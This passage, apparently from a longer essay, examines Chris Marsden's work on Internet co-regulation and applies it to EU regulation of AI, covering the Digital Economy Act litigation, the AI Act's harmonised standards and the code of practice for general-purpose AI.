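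The EU could have enforced the exclusion by legislating for all such schemes, or dropped it and built protection for rights into them. Marsden favours building in protection, which is more realistic because the exclusion did not stop private bodies from making decisions about speech. The exclusion still rested on the sound principle that a legislature, not a private body, should decide which speech is illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation accepts this principle in *Internet regulation, responsibility and safety*, where it argues that the law should define harmful content and that the removal process should be independent of government. The 2016 Agreement has no equivalent exclusion.

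### What the courts could correct

The Digital Economy Act 2010, which Parliament rushed through just before that year's election, tested co-regulation with full statutory backing. Copyright owners would report suspected file-sharers to Internet providers, which would send warnings and keep lists of repeat offenders. Industry could write the detailed code, and if it did not, Ofcom would. Ministers could later order providers to slow or suspend a subscriber's connection. The index to Marsden's book has entries for the Act's "impracticality" and its judicial review.

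BT and another provider, TalkTalk, asked the High Court to review these provisions. They argued that the scheme was disproportionate and broke EU rules on privacy, electronic commerce and the notification of technical regulations. In April 2011 the court rejected these arguments, holding that Parliament had wide discretion in balancing the interests of copyright owners and users. The providers won only one point, that EU law did not allow the government to charge them for part of Ofcom's costs. The Court of Appeal largely agreed in 2012 and relieved them of a further charge.

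The judges could therefore test the scheme against higher law, but not ask whether it would work or whether Parliament had debated it properly. Marsden's 2012 article describes British courts as "non-interventionist" and contrasts them with courts abroad. In 2009 the French Constitutional Council struck down a public authority's power to cut off file-sharers' internet access without a judge's order. In the *Scarlet* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic, partly because the filter might block lawful material. Judicial review protects rights better where judges have a strong legal text and are willing to apply it.

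Courts can also extend a private system to new uses. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the filter it had built for the IWF's list to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT had adopted the filter voluntarily, for a purpose hardly anyone opposed, but courts could now order its use in copyright disputes.

The warning scheme never came into operation, for political reasons. In 2014 the government backed a voluntary programme of warnings instead. This was a move from statutory co-regulation to state-supported self-regulation, the reverse of the shift in Marsden's book.

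### What reviewers made of the book

Academic reviewers were favourable. Ni Loideain (2012), in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, called the book "an invaluable source of information" for people interested in regulatory reform. Martina Gillen, quoted on the publisher's page for Marsden (2011), commended its pragmatic attempt to escape the choice between state regulation and self-management. According to a longer Australian review, the book's most important achievement was to place the Internet within general regulatory theory. The IWF's case supports that judgement, because its legal position depends on precedents about company takeovers and care homes.

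The Australian reviewer also complained that Marsden promises to identify successful practices but doesn't explain clearly how he measures success. Marsden could reply that the underlying study asked every body it studied the same questions, and that the book condenses much longer research. This answers only part of the complaint, because the common questions produce comparable descriptions but don't establish how to weigh a good appeals process against weak enforcement.

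The same reviewer found the conclusions only loosely connected to the case studies, and hoped that Marsden's next book, with Ian Brown, would develop them. Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2013) of that next book accused Marsden and Brown of assuming that policymakers will promptly fix their errors with more policy. The Digital Economy Act partly supports this accusation, since ministers took four years to set aside a scheme that never started. Marsden's defence is that a private code is easier to amend than a statute, which is one reason to use co-regulation.

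Finally, the reviewer thought that Australia's long experience of co-regulation in broadcasting and telecommunications justified less optimism than Marsden showed, but he didn't name a scheme that had failed. He conceded that Marsden presents co-regulation only as an option that officials should always consider, not as a cure for everything. The reviewer also remarked that Australian officials rarely, if ever, assess how a regulatory scheme affects fundamental rights, which provides a better reply to his objection. Australia has therefore mostly tried co-regulation without the rights safeguards that Marsden thinks it needs, so disappointing results there would not count against Marsden's version.

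## Applying co-regulation to artificial intelligence

When Marsden studied hotlines and ratings bodies in 2007, people made most of the judgments about content. By the late 2010s, large platforms were giving much of that work to software. Marsden and Meyer's *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence* (2019) advised the European Parliament on who should supervise this software. They used "AI" to mean automated content recognition, software that flags bot accounts and suspected disinformation. They thought it was better at spotting bots than at judging what a text means, and warned against letting it remove posts without human checks.

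### Six options for moderation by software

The study has six options, which run from no new rules to a public regulator.

| Option | What it involves | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Status quo | Each company enforces its own terms of service | Google and Facebook set different rules on adverts before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum |
| 1. Non-audited self-regulation | Companies agree on a code and report on themselves | Santa Clara Principles (content moderation) |
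| 2. Audited self-regulation | An auditor publishes checks on whether members follow the code | Global Network Initiative |
| 3. Formal self-regulator | EU institutions recognise a body that can settle disputes and expel members | PEGI |
| 4. Formal co-regulation | A parliament or regulator approves the industry's code and can replace it | Nominet |
| 5. Statutory regulation | A public regulator licenses content providers and their moderation systems | Broadcasting regulators |

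Under formal co-regulation, a statute sets principles, an independent regulator designs a scheme that follows them, and industry codes supply the detail. Marsden and Meyer suggest as one such principle that no platform may suspend an account until a person has checked the software's finding, and that the account holder must be able to appeal.

Suppose the software wrongly flags a campaigner as a bot because she posts every few minutes. Under option 0, the company can delete her account under its terms of service, and she can complain only to the company. Under option 4, an employee has to review the account before the company deletes it, and she can take her case to an independent adjudicator. The regulator would refuse to approve an industry code that left out either safeguard.

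The study's recommendations don't fit this analysis well. Marsden and Meyer concentrate on options 1 to 3 because they think formal regulation is unlikely and legislating on speech may be premature. But they write that robust co-regulation is more likely than self-regulation to guarantee human control of AI. They know of no satisfactory audited self-regulation on the Internet without a legal backstop, and they rate options 4 and 5 higher for protecting fundamental rights. Their summary proposes a "self- or co-regulatory" council to hear appeals, but their last chapter places it under option 3.

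The two positions are compatible if the first is a forecast about politics and the second a judgement about what works. The forecast proved wrong within four years. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform may still suspend an account automatically, but it must give reasons and can't rely on software alone to decide the user's complaint. The EU's disinformation code was voluntary in 2018. It became a code of conduct under the Act in 2025, and the largest platforms that sign it must pay for independent audits.

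### How the AI Act delegates technical detail

The AI Act of 2024 uses co-regulation on a larger scale. Its strictest rules for AI systems on the market apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would meet the rules in this order:

1. The Act states essential requirements. The software needs risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't give figures for any of these.
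2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards that fill in the detail.
3. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
4. The Commission reviews each finished standard. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the standard then gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take its software to meet the requirements the standard covers.

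The company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way. Few companies are likely to do so, because the presumption of compliance is valuable and most providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance without an outside inspector.

This procedure satisfies even the EU's strict 2003 definition of co-regulation. It also gives the European Commission a backstop power to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or protect fundamental rights too weakly. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that the Parliament and member states can object to a standard after publication, and that the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. But it also said that it has no power to interfere in technical content if a standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law.

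### Engineers and acceptable risk

In *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, Cantero Gamito and Marsden treat this system as co-regulation and are wary of it. They accept that it brings in expertise and can adapt to new technology, but they also cite conflicts of interest, weak accountability and a "lack of competence to assess human rights challenges".

Their 2024 journal article of the same title focuses on residual risk, which is what remains after a company has taken precautions. A standard for ladders can state how much weight a rung must bear. For the recruitment software, engineers can measure how much more often it rejects qualified women than qualified men, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate. Cantero Gamito and Marsden doubt that technical experts should set such thresholds. They also argue that civil society groups have too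 little expertise and representation on the committees to influence them, and that elected politicians have little oversight of the result.

They want affected groups to take part from the first draft through later revisions, and standards bodies to be open about how they identify risks. They also call for better training, certification and surveillance, and for risk assessments that account for each country's language, institutions and culture.

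More participation would bring neglected harms to the committee's attention, but it doesn't settle who decides when the participants disagree. Local assessments also conflict with the commercial purpose of a European standard, which is to let a company comply once and sell everywhere. Legislators could solve these problems more directly by setting the most contested thresholds themselves and leaving the methods of measurement to the engineers.

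Marsden was harsher in public. In June 2023, Monash University (2023) quoted him as saying that the Act, then still a draft, "could actually deregulate the AI industry, compared to national laws in Europe". In his undated slides, *AI Co-regulation*, he calls for transparency and co-regulatory codes of conduct "with teeth", so he objects to this version of co-regulation rather than to the method.

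His fear of deregulation has a legal basis, because an EU regulation limits the stricter rules that member states can make in the same field. A weak standard could therefore lower protection across the Union. The final Act reduces this danger by letting national authorities act against a system that meets every requirement but still threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. But they would have to discover the harm first, which is difficult when applicants don't know why the software rejected them.

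### Other views on delegating the rules

Other scholars share the worry about rights. The CE mark, which appears on toys and electrical goods, and the standards behind it have long been used for product safety. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never used them to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

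The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung are more sceptical than Marsden. They think the product-safety model is a poor way to protect fundamental rights, and object that the Act leaves too much to standards bodies and companies' self-assessments. If they are right, better representation on JTC 21 would not be enough. Their objection is strongest where a standard sets an acceptable level of harm. It is weaker for a standard on logging, which specifies what records a system must keep, because regulators need those records to investigate violations of rights.

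Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, would delegate more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence.

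The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for accidents, which are easy to count, but discrimination by recruitment software often goes unnoticed.

The case for standards starts from the law's vagueness. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) notes that legislators deliberately kept the high-risk requirements abstract, which makes them hard to apply. A small company can't derive a testing procedure from the words "appropriate level of accuracy", so somebody has to write one, and engineers are better placed to do that than legislators. Supporters of co-regulation also claim that private bodies work faster than legislators, and the AI Act has tested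 this claim.

### The standards in late 2026

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the Council of the EU, a second request moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS described the result as a conflict between speed and consensus, with critics objecting that using fewer drafters weakened the agreement that gives a standard its authority.

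The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then changed the law to fit the delay. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators gave the late standards as one reason, along with the late appointment of national authorities. Private committees had therefore helped to delay the law, and the backstop power did not prevent this because the common specifications were also late.

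The first standard with legal effect is EN 18286 on quality management, which covers how a company should organise and document its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In July, the Luxembourg government still listed the standards on risk management, bias, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The criticism that engineers might decide which risks to rights are acceptable concerns these standards, so it is still a prediction.

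Co-regulation of artificial intelligence in the EU has been slow. The EU took about three years and two months to turn the Commission's proposal for the AI Act into law. Three years and five months passed between the first request for standards and the first citation of one.

The process has been secretive as well as slow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas and minutes directly, although seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee.

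The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards and was working to involve civil society, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Consumers had some representation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But one consumer group's presence is little evidence of how balanced the whole committee was, and outsiders can't assess that balance without a list of members and their employers.

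### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. For these duties, the EU used a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the text after consulting more than 1,000 interested parties. They published it in July 2025, less than a year after the work began. The code took much less time than the standards, but a public office managed the timetable, so this is not evidence that private bodies are quicker.

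The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its remaining duties. Meta publicly refused to sign.

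A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. For signatories, the European Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, which corresponds to the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, where the gentlest measures sit. The Office has since moved up a level. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The code has fewer signatories than that, so some requests must have gone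 to companies that had not signed it.

Persuasion works only if companies believe that sanctions could follow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Marsden warned about Potemkin regulators among private bodies, but a public regulator can fail in the same way.

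### Placing both instruments on the scale

The placements below apply the wording of Marsden's twelve-step scale and are not his own.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts on a private standards committee | Independent experts in a process the AI Office runs |
| What the state does first | Sets the requirements and requests the standards | Sets the duties and organises the drafting |
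| What the state does afterwards | Reviews each standard and decides whether to cite it | Assesses whether the code is adequate |
| Whether companies must use it | No | No |
| What companies gain | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |
| Step | 8 | 8 |

Step 3, where government formally approves standards, is too low for harmonised standards because the Commission also sets their aims in advance, as at step 8. The Commission's observers and the progress reports it receives every six months resemble the auditing at step 9, but step 9 also requires a compulsory scheme.

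The code is at step 8 because the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it was adequate. This is only an approximate match, since the scale is for schemes run by a private body, and here the AI Office handles enforcement.

Cave and Marsden count only steps 9 to 11 as co-regulation, so neither instrument qualifies on their scale. That result is hard to accept, because both instruments were backed by binding duties and the state could replace either text if it was inadequate. The scale measures whether a scheme is compulsory, but not whether a voluntary scheme helps companies meet compulsory duties. On this point, Marsden's looser definition of co-regulation as legislation combined with private rule-making is a better guide to the AI Act than the scale.

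### Whether the book was a template for AI law

Marsden himself makes the clearest use of *Internet Co-Regulation* in work on AI. In 2019, Marsden and Meyer cited the book on PEGI, Nominet and the EU's funding of web standards, but they based their six options on a scale by the media researcher Andrea Millwood Hargrave rather than on the book's twelve steps. His 2024 article with Cantero Gamito applies the concept of co-regulation directly to the AI Act.

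Work outside this circle uses similar ideas but shows little sign of borrowing them from Marsden. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the code "a co-regulatory instrument" without mentioning him, and the term was common in Australia two decades before his book. The same entry wrongly states that the code provides a presumption of conformity, which the EU's legislators expressly ruled out in the Digital Omnibus. Analysts can evidently use the term without the finer distinctions that Marsden intended.

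The book can't have been the template for the Act's most important co-regulatory feature, its reliance on standards. The Commission traces that method to the "New Approach" of 1985, 26 years before the book appeared, and to a 2012 regulation that organised it. Cantero Gamito and Marsden likewise trace the Act to product liability and European consumer law.

Marsden's most direct route to legislators was the 2019 study, which the European Parliament commissioned. Its recommendations for human review, appeals and audits resemble parts of the Digital Services Act, but the study attributes the idea of an appeals council to the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, and civil society groups had published similar principles in 2018. Proving influence would require more specific evidence, such as a drafter's note or an impact assessment that relied on the book.
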